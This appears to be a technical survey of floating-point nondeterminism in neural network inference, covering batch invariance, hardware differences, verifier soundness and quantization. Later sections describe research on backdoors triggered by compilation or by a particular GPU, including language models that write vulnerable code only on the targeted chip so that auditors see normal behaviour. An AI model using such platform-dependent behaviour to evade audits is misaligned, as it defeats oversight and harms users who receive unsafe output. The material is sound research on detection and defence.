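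Once two runs choose different tokens, their texts can keep diverging because the model reads each token it has written before it chooses the next. Yuan and colleagues describe rounding errors that build up over a long answer until the text changes. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found a more sudden process. It compared the intermediate results that a model stores for each token when a request runs inside a batch with those from a reference run that used a fixed order. The gap between the two runs showed no upward trend until the first different token, where it jumped, by a factor of more than 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. Long answers therefore seem to diverge more often mainly because they contain more near-ties between candidate tokens.

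Chu and colleagues tested five models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and batching changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 0.48% on a set of maths problems. At that rate, if the changes were independent, a 1,000-token answer would have less than a 1% chance of containing none.

### Thread timing or batch size?

The common explanation for outputs that change between runs is the timing of parallel threads. Some GPU programs use atomic additions, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every part is added, but not the order, which depends on which core finishes first. The same program can then return different results on identical data, which is called run-to-run nondeterminism. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the changing order to thread scheduling.

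*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that thread timing is not the usual cause of outputs that change between runs. They multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. The multiplication used parallel cores and floating-point rounding, so the two together are not enough to make results vary.

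Generating text normally involves no atomic additions, because there are usually enough separate sums to give each core its own. When a program has to split a sum, it can store the partial results and add them in a fixed order. Some other routines still use atomic additions, including one that is common in training. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also describes a classic way of splitting matrix multiplications that uses them. Atomic additions therefore cause some run-to-run nondeterminism, but they do not explain most of the variation users see in outputs.

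A server processes many requests together as a batch because this uses the GPU more efficiently. The standard kernels lack batch invariance, meaning that the size of the batch affects how the GPU adds the numbers in each request, even though numbers from different requests never mix. A large batch has enough work to keep the cores busy, so each sum can stay on one core. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them or switches to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order.

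Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by computing the first row of a matrix product twice, once alone and once with 2,047 other rows. The two results should be equal, but they differed by up to 1,669.25. The difference is so large because the products being added were as large as a million and mostly cancelled. Repeating the test gives exactly the same difference, so each calculation is deterministic.

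In attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens, the summation order can also depend on how the server splits up a single request. A kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens needs four blocks to cover 128 tokens if it handles them all together. If 80 of them are already in memory and the kernel handles those separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. The partial sums then differ even if no other user is on the server.

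A server can be deterministic, always giving the same answers to the same set of requests, and still look random to each user. Users control only their own request, while the batch size, which can change the output, depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) both adopt this explanation.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences arose at later tokens.

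The same test with batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of additions fixed, gave 1,000 identical completions. Only the kernels changed, so this is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same sequences twice alone, as a control, and once in a batch of 32. The two solitary runs matched at all 32,640 steps, while batching changed the top token at 62 of them.

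### Differences between machines

Timing can still matter indirectly, by affecting which algorithm the software picks. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) found this in image classifiers in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran the same models with the same inputs on 75 hardware platforms, and one input could produce up to 26 different output vectors.

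Of these platforms, 64 used CPUs. Each CPU gave the same result on every run, but results differed between CPUs. The main causes were differences in how many values a chip can process in one instruction and how many cores share the work, both of which change the order of additions. Some of the differences between Intel chips disappeared on machines with more cores, because each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions.

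Thirty-nine of the 99 GPU outputs varied between runs because of auto-tuning. The framework timed each convolution algorithm only once, so a busy memory bus could change which one it picked. On one Nvidia P100, 33 repeats used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs. When Schlögl and colleagues controlled for the causes they had identified, the outputs no longer varied, which ruled out a race between threads.

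The predicted label rarely changed. In one example where it did, two Intel processors labelled a picture "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor labelled it "Coat" with 0.49999996. Such inputs are uncommon in ordinary data, though an attacker can search for them.

Cooper and colleagues found similar differences on recent GPUs. They ran the same auto-tuning search on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for nine sizes of matrix multiplication. The search selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of the sizes, and repeating it on one GPU gave a different configuration for one size. They also ran seven test multiplications in FP32 through Nvidia's standard library, and none gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs. The largest differences were about five millionths of the output's scale.

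### How much the answers and scores change

Yuan and colleagues made the most detailed study of how this affects test scores. They ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The runs in the following table used greedy decoding with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a larger set of mathematics problems.

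| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | MATH500 problems with differing texts | Average position of first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 99.6% | token 65 |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 86.0% | token 395 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 5.8% | token 1,826 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three questions, since the test has only 30 questions worth 3.33 points each. On MATH500 the standard deviation was about nine times smaller, although nearly every answer in BF16 differed in wording somewhere. Most flips replace one reasonable continuation with another, and the model reaches the same result. Still, the variation on AIME'24 could easily reverse the ranking of two models. With four L40S GPUs, changing only the batch size gave three scores with a standard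 deviation of 13.47 points.

Answer length also varied. For the same model on AIME'24 in BF16, its standard deviation on a single question averaged about 9,200 tokens, with answers limited to 32,768 tokens. For the two models that do not write long reasoning, it was only about 100 to 200 tokens.

FP32 makes near-ties much less likely to flip, but some can still flip. The zero in the table is for one model on 30 questions. On the hardest set of programming problems, the same model's FP32 answers still diverged in 24% of cases. Yuan and colleagues did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters, or GPUs other than the A100 and L40S.

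Turning random sampling back on does not remove the effect, because the order of additions also changes the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies changes in token probabilities directly, rather than only changes in the text. Averaging over more answers can make test scores more stable. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME'24 question in BF16, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across configurations. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.37 points. It was higher in FP32 with 64 answers, at 0.74 points, so ordinary sampling noise probably accounts for much of the variation at that sample size.

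Some apparent nondeterminism comes from changes in the input rather than from arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so the model received different prompts when their tests ran past midnight. This alone could make outputs appear to diverge between GPUs for up to 37.6% of the prompts.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a system is batch-invariant because they tried too few input lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the input length and batch size for one small model in BF16. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of steps, but a batch of 32 never changed it. With 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed it. In the cases with no change, the library's kernels happened to add in the same order. Tests at 512 tokens alone would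 have missed the changes at 384.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to the few it scores highest. Near-ties can then occur between expert scores inside the network as well as at its output. If rounding swaps the last expert chosen with the first one left out, the layer computes a different function.

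In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how splitting a model between GPU and CPU affects its answers. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose experts take up more memory than many GPUs have, so programs such as llama.cpp run some experts on the GPU and the rest on the CPU. Moving the experts of 12 layers to the GPU left only 5 of 56 answers to maths problems unchanged. Restarting with the same placement reproduced all 56, so the placement caused the changes, not random variation between runs. By default, llama.cpp chooses the placement based on the free memory at startup, so an unrelated program can change the answers. When an idle process occupied 4 GiB of GPU memory, only 3 of 16 answers stayed the same over their first 2,048 tokens.

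Gu and colleagues introduced differences the size of rounding errors into some of the experts. This changed at least one of the selected experts in 15.8% of routing decisions. Running the router in FP32 reduced the figure only to 13.5%, because its inputs still differed slightly.

In training, the effect can change the weights. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared mixture-of-experts models trained with the work divided among processors in different ways. The models were equally good, but they differed about 80% as much as models trained from different random seeds. A model without experts was far more stable. If a developer verifies a mixture-of-experts model and then retrains it on a different arrangement of processors, the certificate does not apply to the new model, even with the same data and seed.

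Routing also weakens the previous section's argument that rounding error is rarely a problem for ordinary classifiers because the slack in a certificate is usually far larger. That argument assumes that small errors inside the network stay fairly small. At a routing tie, the network's output can jump even with exact arithmetic, so the network has no Lipschitz constant there, and a tiny rounding error before the router can become a large one after it. The model in the 1,000-request test was also a mixture of experts, so routing changes may have contributed to its 80 different completions.

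### Refusals that depend on the batch

Safety evaluations often measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, but they usually don't consider whether batch size affects the answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this at temperature 0 on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Changing the batch changed the automatic scorer's result for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

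A larger comparison of 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%, and safety prompts were no more affected than ordinary ones. Changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse. These figures come from automatic scoring alone, so they may include many false alarms of the kind that Kadadekar removed from the first test. The best warning sign was how often batching changed a model's text in general. The type of safety training made no detectable difference.

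Kadadekar also reran 55 suspicious cases on an H100 GPU. With standard kernels, the model switched between refusing and complying, or its score changed in some other way, in 22 of them. With batch-invariant kernels, none changed. The order of additions was therefore enough to change whether these small models refused some borderline requests, but the evidence does not cover large models.

Safety monitors that read a model's internal values may be less sensitive to batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on those values, and confirmed an earlier finding that batch size barely changes the values a model computes while reading a prompt.

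### One proof, many execution orders

Practical soundness allows for this variation because it covers every output that the deployment environment can produce. A model running alone on one GPU with fixed kernels may produce just one output per input. A public server's environment includes every batch size, every way of splitting a prompt and every type of GPU in use. A proof that follows the summation order for a single request covers only that order.

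One remedy is to use a bound on rounding error that holds for any summation order, such as the n·u bound. If no order can move any score by more than δ, a classifier whose margin exceeds 2δ gives the same answer in every order. This can work well for images with a large margin.

Generated text is harder to verify, because the margin between the top two logits has to be large enough at every token. In the test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other at 4.3% of steps, and all 62 flips happened at those steps. An answer of several hundred tokens will usually include a few of them. An attempt to prove that the whole text is the same in every summation order will then normally fail, even with a better verifier, because the claim is often false. A developer can instead fix the order, which slows the system down, or prove a weaker property that holds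 whichever text the model produces.

A refusal rate measured with one prompt at a time also applies only to that setting, and Kadadekar recommends testing with the batch size and kernels that the real service uses. The batch size on a busy server keeps changing, so a thorough test needs to cover several sizes. Repeating the test at one size will not reveal whether results depend on batch size, since they can be identical every time and still change when more users arrive.

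## Networks that behave differently on different machines

When batch size or core count changes the order of additions in an ordinary network, the result usually changes only in its last digits. But someone who chooses the weights can make that small difference change the network's answer. Szász and colleagues built such networks to show that a verifier can be sound in theory but not in practice.

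### A sum that depends on the machine

The trick extends the earlier sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on the order of addition. It adds w, −w and 512 ones in FP32, where w = 2²⁴. The exact total is 512.

If the program adds the ones first, no rounding occurs. It reaches 512, adds w to get 16,777,728, which FP32 can represent because it is even, and subtracts w to get 512 again. If it starts with w, each added 1 is lost to rounding, so the total is still 2²⁴ after 512 additions, and subtracting w leaves 0.

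Other arrangements give different results. Suppose the list is w, 512 ones, −w, and two cores each add half of it. The first core loses its 256 ones to rounding when it adds them to w, but the second keeps its 256 ones because it adds them together before adding −w.

| How the program adds the numbers | Result |
|---|---|
| FP32, ones before w and −w | 512 |
| FP32, w first and −w last, one core | 0 |
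| FP32, w first and −w last, two cores | 256 |
| FP64, any order | 512 |

A neuron that computes this sum therefore outputs a number that depends on the format, the order of additions and the number of cores. The results would differ by at most 1 if the sum contained a single 1, but with 512 of them the difference is too large for later rounding to remove. The rest of the network can respond to this output like any other signal, even though it carries no information about the image.

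### When interval bounds hold and when they fail

Interval analysis handles such a neuron correctly if the verifier performs operations in the same order and at the same precision as the deployed program. Suppose the verifier's intervals contain the deployed values of two numbers to be added. The exact sum of those values then lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger, so if the verifier rounds its lower end down and its upper end up, the new interval contains the deployed result. The same argument applies to each later operation through to the output. The order must match because the argument requires every intermediate sum in the program to have a counterpart in the verifier.

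Following the order of additions requires knowing it, and library makers seldom document it, but researchers can sometimes recover it by experiment. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs how the numerical library NumPy adds a list on one Apple laptop chip, with eight running totals inside each block of 128 numbers, and confirms the reconstruction bit for bit. *Hawkeye* (2026) does something similar for the matrix units inside GPUs. It gives a group of products values that cancel to zero, using the same effect that the planted neuron exploits, and checks whether the final bits change. If they don't, the hardware adds that group together before combining it with the rest.

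If the environment may use any order, however, no single order is safe for the verifier, as the sum above shows. Any fixed order starts by adding the numbers at two particular positions in the list. If those numbers are w and −w and all the others are ones, the verifier's first step gives exactly 0, every later step is exact, and it ends with the interval [512, 512]. A machine that adds the ones to w before adding −w returns 0.

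It might seem that the verifier could avoid this by sorting the numbers first, so that their positions no longer matter. Szász and colleagues show that sorting does not repair the problem, and the same numbers illustrate it:

- Sorted by absolute value, smallest first, the ones come before w and −w. Every step is exact, and the interval is [512, 512].
- Sorted by absolute value, largest first, w and −w cancel at once. The interval is again [512, 512].
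- Sorted from lowest to highest, −w comes first. FP32 represents every whole number between −2²⁴ and 0, so adding the ones is exact and the interval is still [512, 512].
- Sorted from highest to lowest, w comes first and the interval widens to [0, 1024], which does contain 0. But if −1 replaces every 1, this order is exact as well and gives [−512, −512], while a machine that starts with −w returns 0.

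So each way of sorting fails on this sum or on its mirror image.

### Is the worst order hard to find?

A verifier could cover every order of addition by finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but there are far too many orders to try them all. Three numbers can be added in 3 ways and ten numbers in more than 34 million, and a neuron often has hundreds of inputs.

Szász and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method exists, but nobody has proved this for the problem a verifier faces. The closest proven result is in Kao and Wang's *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*, which rates a summation order by a bound on its error. The bound is u times the sum of the absolute values of all the intermediate totals. For w, −w and 1, cancelling first gives totals of 0 and 1 and a bound of 2⁻²⁴. Adding w and 1 first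 gives totals of w + 1 and 1 and a bound of about 1.

Kao and Wang proved that finding the order of addition with the smallest error bound is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. They showed that a fast method for doing this could also determine whether a set of whole numbers can be split into triples with equal sums, which is a known hard problem. But a verifier needs the orders that produce the most extreme actual results, not the smallest error bound. Kao and Wang's result makes it plausible that finding those orders is also hard, but doesn't prove it.

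The conjecture is also about exact extremes, whereas the cruder n·u bound is easy to compute. For the 514 numbers above, this bound puts the result within about 1,030 of 512, whatever the order. That range includes the dangerous 0, so a verifier using the bound would not miss it, but might also reject many harmless networks.

Changing the arithmetic would remove the need to search. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that a sum held in a wide enough accumulator and rounded only once has the same bits in every order. The sum above would then always be 512. A fixed order gives the verifier a single function to check, but it does not alone make a network safe. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) proved that under any given order, floating-point networks with common activation functions can represent essentially any function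 on their floating-point inputs, including bad ones.

### The test on existing verifiers

Szász and colleagues tested the argument on an MNIST digit classifier. They planted neurons that responded to numerical precision or to the order of additions, ran the modified networks in eight deployment environments, and checked them with eight verifiers in ten configurations.

The same weights classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. Random guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right, so the network was giving wrong answers systematically in the second environment.

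Every verifier missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of the order-dependent cases. This includes verifiers that account for their own rounding errors, because doing so only protects a claim about the ideal network. Zombori and colleagues had to make a solver miscalculate, but here a verifier can certify a network that fails when it runs even if the verifier's own calculations are correct.

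The precision failure is more serious than the order failure. People commonly run a network in FP32 after checking it in FP64, so the precision failure could easily arise in practice. The hardest order case never triggered in the eight environments tested, because none of them added numbers in the order that would have exposed the verifiers' error. The verifiers were still wrong about an environment that might use any order.

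The networks also need maliciously chosen weights. The experiment gives no evidence that ordinary training produces a neuron like this, and no estimate of how often networks built without malice receive false certificates. That gives little reassurance to a buyer who receives weights from a stranger, and Szász and colleagues offer no remedy. Small random changes to the weights disabled Zombori and colleagues' design, but those changes are far smaller than the gaps between neighbouring FP32 numbers, so they would not alter weights stored in FP32.

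### Ordinary networks and specially chosen inputs

An unaltered network can also classify an input close to a decision boundary differently on different machines. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that floating-point non-associativity and asynchronous GPU programs can together cause a misclassification even when the input is unchanged. They warn that standard robustness tests, which don't account for the machine, may overestimate how robust a classifier is.

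In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) deliberately searched for inputs that a network classifies differently depending on the linear algebra library it uses. These libraries supply the matrix multiplications that frameworks such as PyTorch run. Their common specification defines what they must compute but not the order of the steps, so two compliant libraries can give different results. The researchers compared six libraries, including Intel's, Apple's and Nvidia's, on three image classifiers in FP32. They started from ordinary test images and counted a success only if the final image was a valid 8-bit picture that the classifier labelled differently under two libraries.

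| Classifier | Pairs of CPU libraries | Nvidia's GPU library against a CPU library |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet (large photograph collection) | 27–44% | 100% |

The large gap in the last two rows probably comes from convolutions. PyTorch appears to use the same convolution code with all the CPU libraries, so the CPU runs differ only in the final dense layers. The GPU has its own convolution code. The Fashion MNIST model has no convolutions and shows no such gap.

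These rates are consistent with Murray's search, which found no 8-bit counterexample to any certificate of an ordinary FP32 model. Murray needed a wrongly classified image inside a certified region, whereas Möller and colleagues could move an image anywhere until it sat almost exactly on a boundary. A verifier would normally not certify a region around such an image, because the ideal margin there is close to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence against certificates, but strong evidence that inputs without certificates can be classified differently on different machines. A company that investigates a reported error on such an input may find that its development machine classifies the image correctly.

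Most of the images lay in small pockets of conflicting inputs, and few were isolated points. The pockets were seldom wider than 100 neighbouring floating-point values between two CPU libraries, but reached about 100,000 between a CPU and a GPU. Möller and colleagues based a defence on this. The server adds a little noise to each input, larger than the pockets, and computes the noise from the input and a secret key. The same input still always gets the same answer, but an attacker can't target a pocket without the key, so the defence fails if the key leaks. The attack success rate fell to zero in two of the three settings tested and to 0.69% in the third, with no loss of accuracy.

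### Compilers

Many developers test a model in its original framework and then compile it for speed. The compiler may, for example, replace (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which rounds differently.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three senses in which compilation can preserve a model: the outputs are identical for every input, the predicted labels are identical for every input, or the labels agree on the inputs tested. They compared three image classifiers before and after compilation with three widely used compilers. In every case, some outputs differed, typically by a millionth or less, but the labels agreed on all 100 test images. These results support only the third claim, and a certificate for the original model carries over only if the second is true.

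An attacker can exploit differences between a model before and after compilation. Chen and colleagues made models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Before compilation, the pattern had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with an official, unmodified compiler, the pattern triggered the behaviour every time. On inputs without the pattern, the compiled and uncompiled models always gave the same predictions.

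The researchers also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face, without altering them. For 31 of the models, they found input patterns that changed the prediction once the model was compiled. The search looked for inputs whose top two scores were nearly equal, so the result shows that near-ties are easy to find in popular models. It is not evidence that anyone planted the patterns or compromised the models.

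Attackers can also plant such differences in language models. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) altered four open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters so that they behaved normally until compiled. The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on average across tasks that included medical questions and robot control, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. Safety tests usually run on the uncompiled model because it is easier to debug, so they would miss the planted behaviour.

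### Models that respond to a chip

Two results from 2026 rely on the processor alone, without a compiler. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered three kinds of image classifier so that one chosen image received different labels on different Nvidia GPUs. In FP32 this worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of GPUs. The exception was a pair that produced bit-identical outputs on one of the models, so there was no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The method works only on images picked in advance, and it became ineffective with more than about four of them in one model.

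*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction for language models. Its altered versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, behave differently on different platforms whatever the prompt. In one demonstration, the model began its answer with an invisible character that identified the machine. The character was correct 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the machines involved. The platforms included Nvidia GPUs, Google's AI chips and server CPUs.

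In the second demonstration, the altered model was given programming tasks that often lead models into security mistakes. It wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of cases on an A100, the targeted GPU, and in 15.7% on an H200. The rate for a comparison model without the harmful training was 11.8%. General test scores changed by less than two percentage points. An auditor with an H200 would have seen a model slightly worse than normal, while customers with A100s would have received vulnerable code far more often. Loose and colleagues write that safety results from the auditor's platform no longer carry over to the deployed one.

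The evidence on FP32 as a defence is mixed. Running the Loose model in FP32 almost completely removed its ability to identify the platform, but the image classifiers in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* were already running in FP32 when they were attacked. These attacks are probably tuned to particular rounding errors, so any change the attacker did not plan for disrupts them. Running the FP32 image models in mixed precision, which is less accurate, cut the attack's success rate to between about 10% and 25%. Removing the smallest tenth of the language model's weights removed its ability to identify the platform as thoroughly as FP32 did. A single step of further training on clean data left the image attack working in about 6% of cases for one type of classifier and in fewer than 1% for the other two.

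Changing the batch size stopped some of the image attacks but left others almost untouched. Loose and colleagues fixed the batch size at one, so their results don't show how well the language-model attack would work on a busy server.

All of these defences were tested against attackers who did not expect them. Loose and colleagues say that an attacker who expected them might get around them, and none of them comes with a proof. The defences also change the model or its arithmetic, so anyone who had verified or audited the original would need to repeat that work on the altered version, using the machine that will run it.

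## Low-precision number formats

Developers also quantize finished models to make them cheaper to run. Quantizing a network means storing its weights, and sometimes computing its intermediate results, in a small set of low-precision values. This rounds numbers far more coarsely than FP32 does, and it changes the weights themselves.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write the usual method as two formulas:

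q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, q_min, q_max)

x̂ = s · (q − z)

The program divides a number x by a scale s, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero point z (the integer that stands for 0), and clamps the result to the range that the integer format can hold. Subtracting z and multiplying by s returns the result to the original units. With s = 0.1, z = 0 and 4-bit integers from −8 to 7, a weight of 0.34 becomes 3 and then 0.3. Rounding alone changes a weight by at most s/2, but clamping can change it more. A weight of 0.92 becomes 9, which is clamped to 7, so the network uses 0.7.

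Suppose a tiny classifier picks class A when the score 0.34a − 0.26b is positive and class B when it is negative. At a = 1 and b = 1.2, the score is 0.028, so it picks A. If each input changes by up to 0.04, the score is still at least 0.004, so a verifier can correctly certify that the classifier will still pick A. Rounding the weights to multiples of s = 0.1 gives 0.3 and −0.3, which changes the score at the original point to 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06. The quantized network therefore picks B even without any change to the input, so the certificate for the original weights does not hold for it.

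Rounding a network's inputs can also break a guarantee that holds without rounding. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) gives a network whose output is at least 2.09375 when one of its inputs is at least 2.09375. With four bits after the binary point, an input of 2.09375 rounds down to 2.0625, and the output can then fall to 2.0625.

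### Accumulators and current formats

The worst-case bound n·u for a sum of n products is of little use in short formats. If the running total is kept in the same format, the bound for 4,096 products is 2 in FP16 and 16 in BF16. When n·u exceeds 1, the bound is too loose to show even whether the sum is positive.

Rounding can cause large errors in low-precision sums. If a program adds 4,096 ones in FP16, one at a time, the total stops growing at 2,048, because the next representable number is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. The same sum stops at 256 in BF16.

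Chips avoid this by adding in a wider accumulator, usually FP32 for 16-bit inputs. The product of two FP16 or two BF16 numbers has few enough digits to fit exactly in FP32, so the error comes from the additions, which have FP32's small n·u, and from one final rounding when the chip stores the result in 16 bits. For BF16, that rounding can change the result by up to 0.4%. The two common 8-bit floating-point formats need a wide accumulator even more, because they store only two or three significand bits, giving a u of 1/8 or 1/16.

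The required width is easy to calculate for integers. Multiplying two k-bit integers gives a product of up to 2k bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the safe width for a sum of n such products as 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits. For 4,096 products of 8-bit values, this is 29 bits, which is why programs usually add in 32-bit registers.

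Language models on phones and laptops mostly use 4-bit weights. Sixteen possible values would be too few for a whole layer, so the formats divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, lists the resulting storage costs, which include the scales:

| Format | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
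| 8-bit integers in groups of 64 | 8.50 |
| Q4_K_M, a mixed format from llama.cpp | 5.00 |
| 4-bit integers in groups of 64 | 4.50 |
| AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample data to choose the 4-bit values | 4.50 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 |

AWQ and GPTQ quantize only the weights. The kernel typically converts them back to 16-bit floating-point numbers before it multiplies, so the sums still depend on the order of addition. A 4-bit language model quantized this way therefore has different weights from the original, and its outputs can still vary with the batch size.

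### Rounding inside matrix units

The calculation for 16-bit inputs assumed that the accumulator rounds like ordinary FP32 arithmetic, but tensor cores, the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs, round differently. They add several products in one step, and Nvidia documents little of how they round, so researchers have to infer it by running test inputs.

Before adding numbers, the hardware shifts the smaller ones so that their digits line up with those of the largest. *Hawkeye* tested what happens to the digits that no longer fit by adding a product of 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ to values of magnitude 1 that cancelled each other out. Rounding to the nearest value, with ties going to the even one, would have given 2⁻²³. The hardware returned 2⁻²⁴, so it had cut off the extra digit.

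Tensor cores cut digits off each term before adding, although earlier work had reported that they round the finished sum towards zero. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) shows the difference by adding 2 and −2⁻⁴⁰ on two generations of tensor cores. Rounding the exact sum towards zero would give the FP32 number just below 2, but the tensor cores return 2 because they lose the small term before the addition. In these tests, tensor cores followed none of the rounding modes in the IEEE 754 floating-point standard.

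*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes the tensor cores of eleven GPUs, including how many digits each keeps when it aligns products for addition and how it rounds the final result. An existing model of the V100 gave different results from the chip on some inputs. The chip sometimes adds products without first putting them into standard scientific notation, so two equal products can affect the sum differently.

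Cutting digits off can cause twice the error of rounding to nearest, so a proof that uses the standard u may give too small an error bound. It can also make a larger input give a smaller result. Suppose a unit adds eight terms at once, keeping digits down to 2⁻²⁴ when the largest term is 1 and one digit more when the largest term is just below 1. Let seven of the terms be 2⁻²⁵. If the eighth is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the unit keeps all seven small terms and returns 1 + 2⁻²³. If the eighth is 1, it drops all seven and returns 1. The argument for interval bounds in the previous section depends on rounding never reversing the order of two results. A verifier that runs such a unit's arithmetic on the two ends of an interval must therefore add an allowance for the lost digits.

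### Verifying integer networks bit for bit

Networks that compute entirely in integers avoid most of these problems. Integer addition is exact and associative as long as the accumulator is wide enough, so the batch size and the number of cores do not affect the result.

If a running total gets too large for its format, the result depends on how the hardware handles the overflow. For example, signed 8-bit integers range from −128 to 127, so 100 + 100 − 100 overflows when computed from left to right. Hardware that saturates, or stops at the largest value, gets 127 − 100 = 27 in that order but 100 if it subtracts first. Hardware that wraps around turns 200 into −56 but still gets 100 in either order. Wrapping therefore keeps the result independent of order, although the result is wrong if the true total doesn't fit.

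The program must also rescale each total before passing it to the next layer. If the scale is a power of two, the program can just shift the bits, but popular frameworks use less convenient scales. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe PyTorch's scheme, which multiplies the integer total by a fixed real number, then rounds and clamps the result. They write that earlier verifiers handled only simpler schemes. Because the factor is a real number, this step still needs a rounding rule, and a bit-exact proof must use the same rule as the deployed program.

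Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, built the first complete verifier for networks quantized to more than one bit. It describes every multiplication, addition and shift as a formula over bits and passes the formula to an SMT solver. They also showed that using more bits does not always make a network more robust. One path through their example network computes h₁ = x/2, h₂ = 1 − h₁ and an output of 1.5·h₂, and cuts off any digits that do not fit. For x = 1.5 the results are:

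| Bits after the binary point | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Three bits give the exact answer, and two bits give one that is too low. One bit gives an answer that is too high, because truncating h₁ makes h₂ larger. The full network is robust around x = 1.5 with one bit or three, but an attack exists with two. Around x = 4.5, only the two-bit version is robust. Verifying the one-bit and three-bit versions therefore doesn't establish whether the two-bit version is robust.

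*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) found similar behaviour in small trained networks. Some safety properties switched erratically between true and false as the number of bits changed, possibly because they were only just true or false to begin with.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a digit classifier with 890 neurons at 6 to 10 bits. Reluplex, which assumes real arithmetic, sometimes gave wrong answers about the quantized versions, and did so more often as the number of bits fell. The network needed more bits to be acceptably robust than to be accurate, so its accuracy was a misleading guide to its robustness. In a separate network that predicted students' grades, using fewer bits increased the largest possible gap between the predicted grades of two students who differed only in gender.

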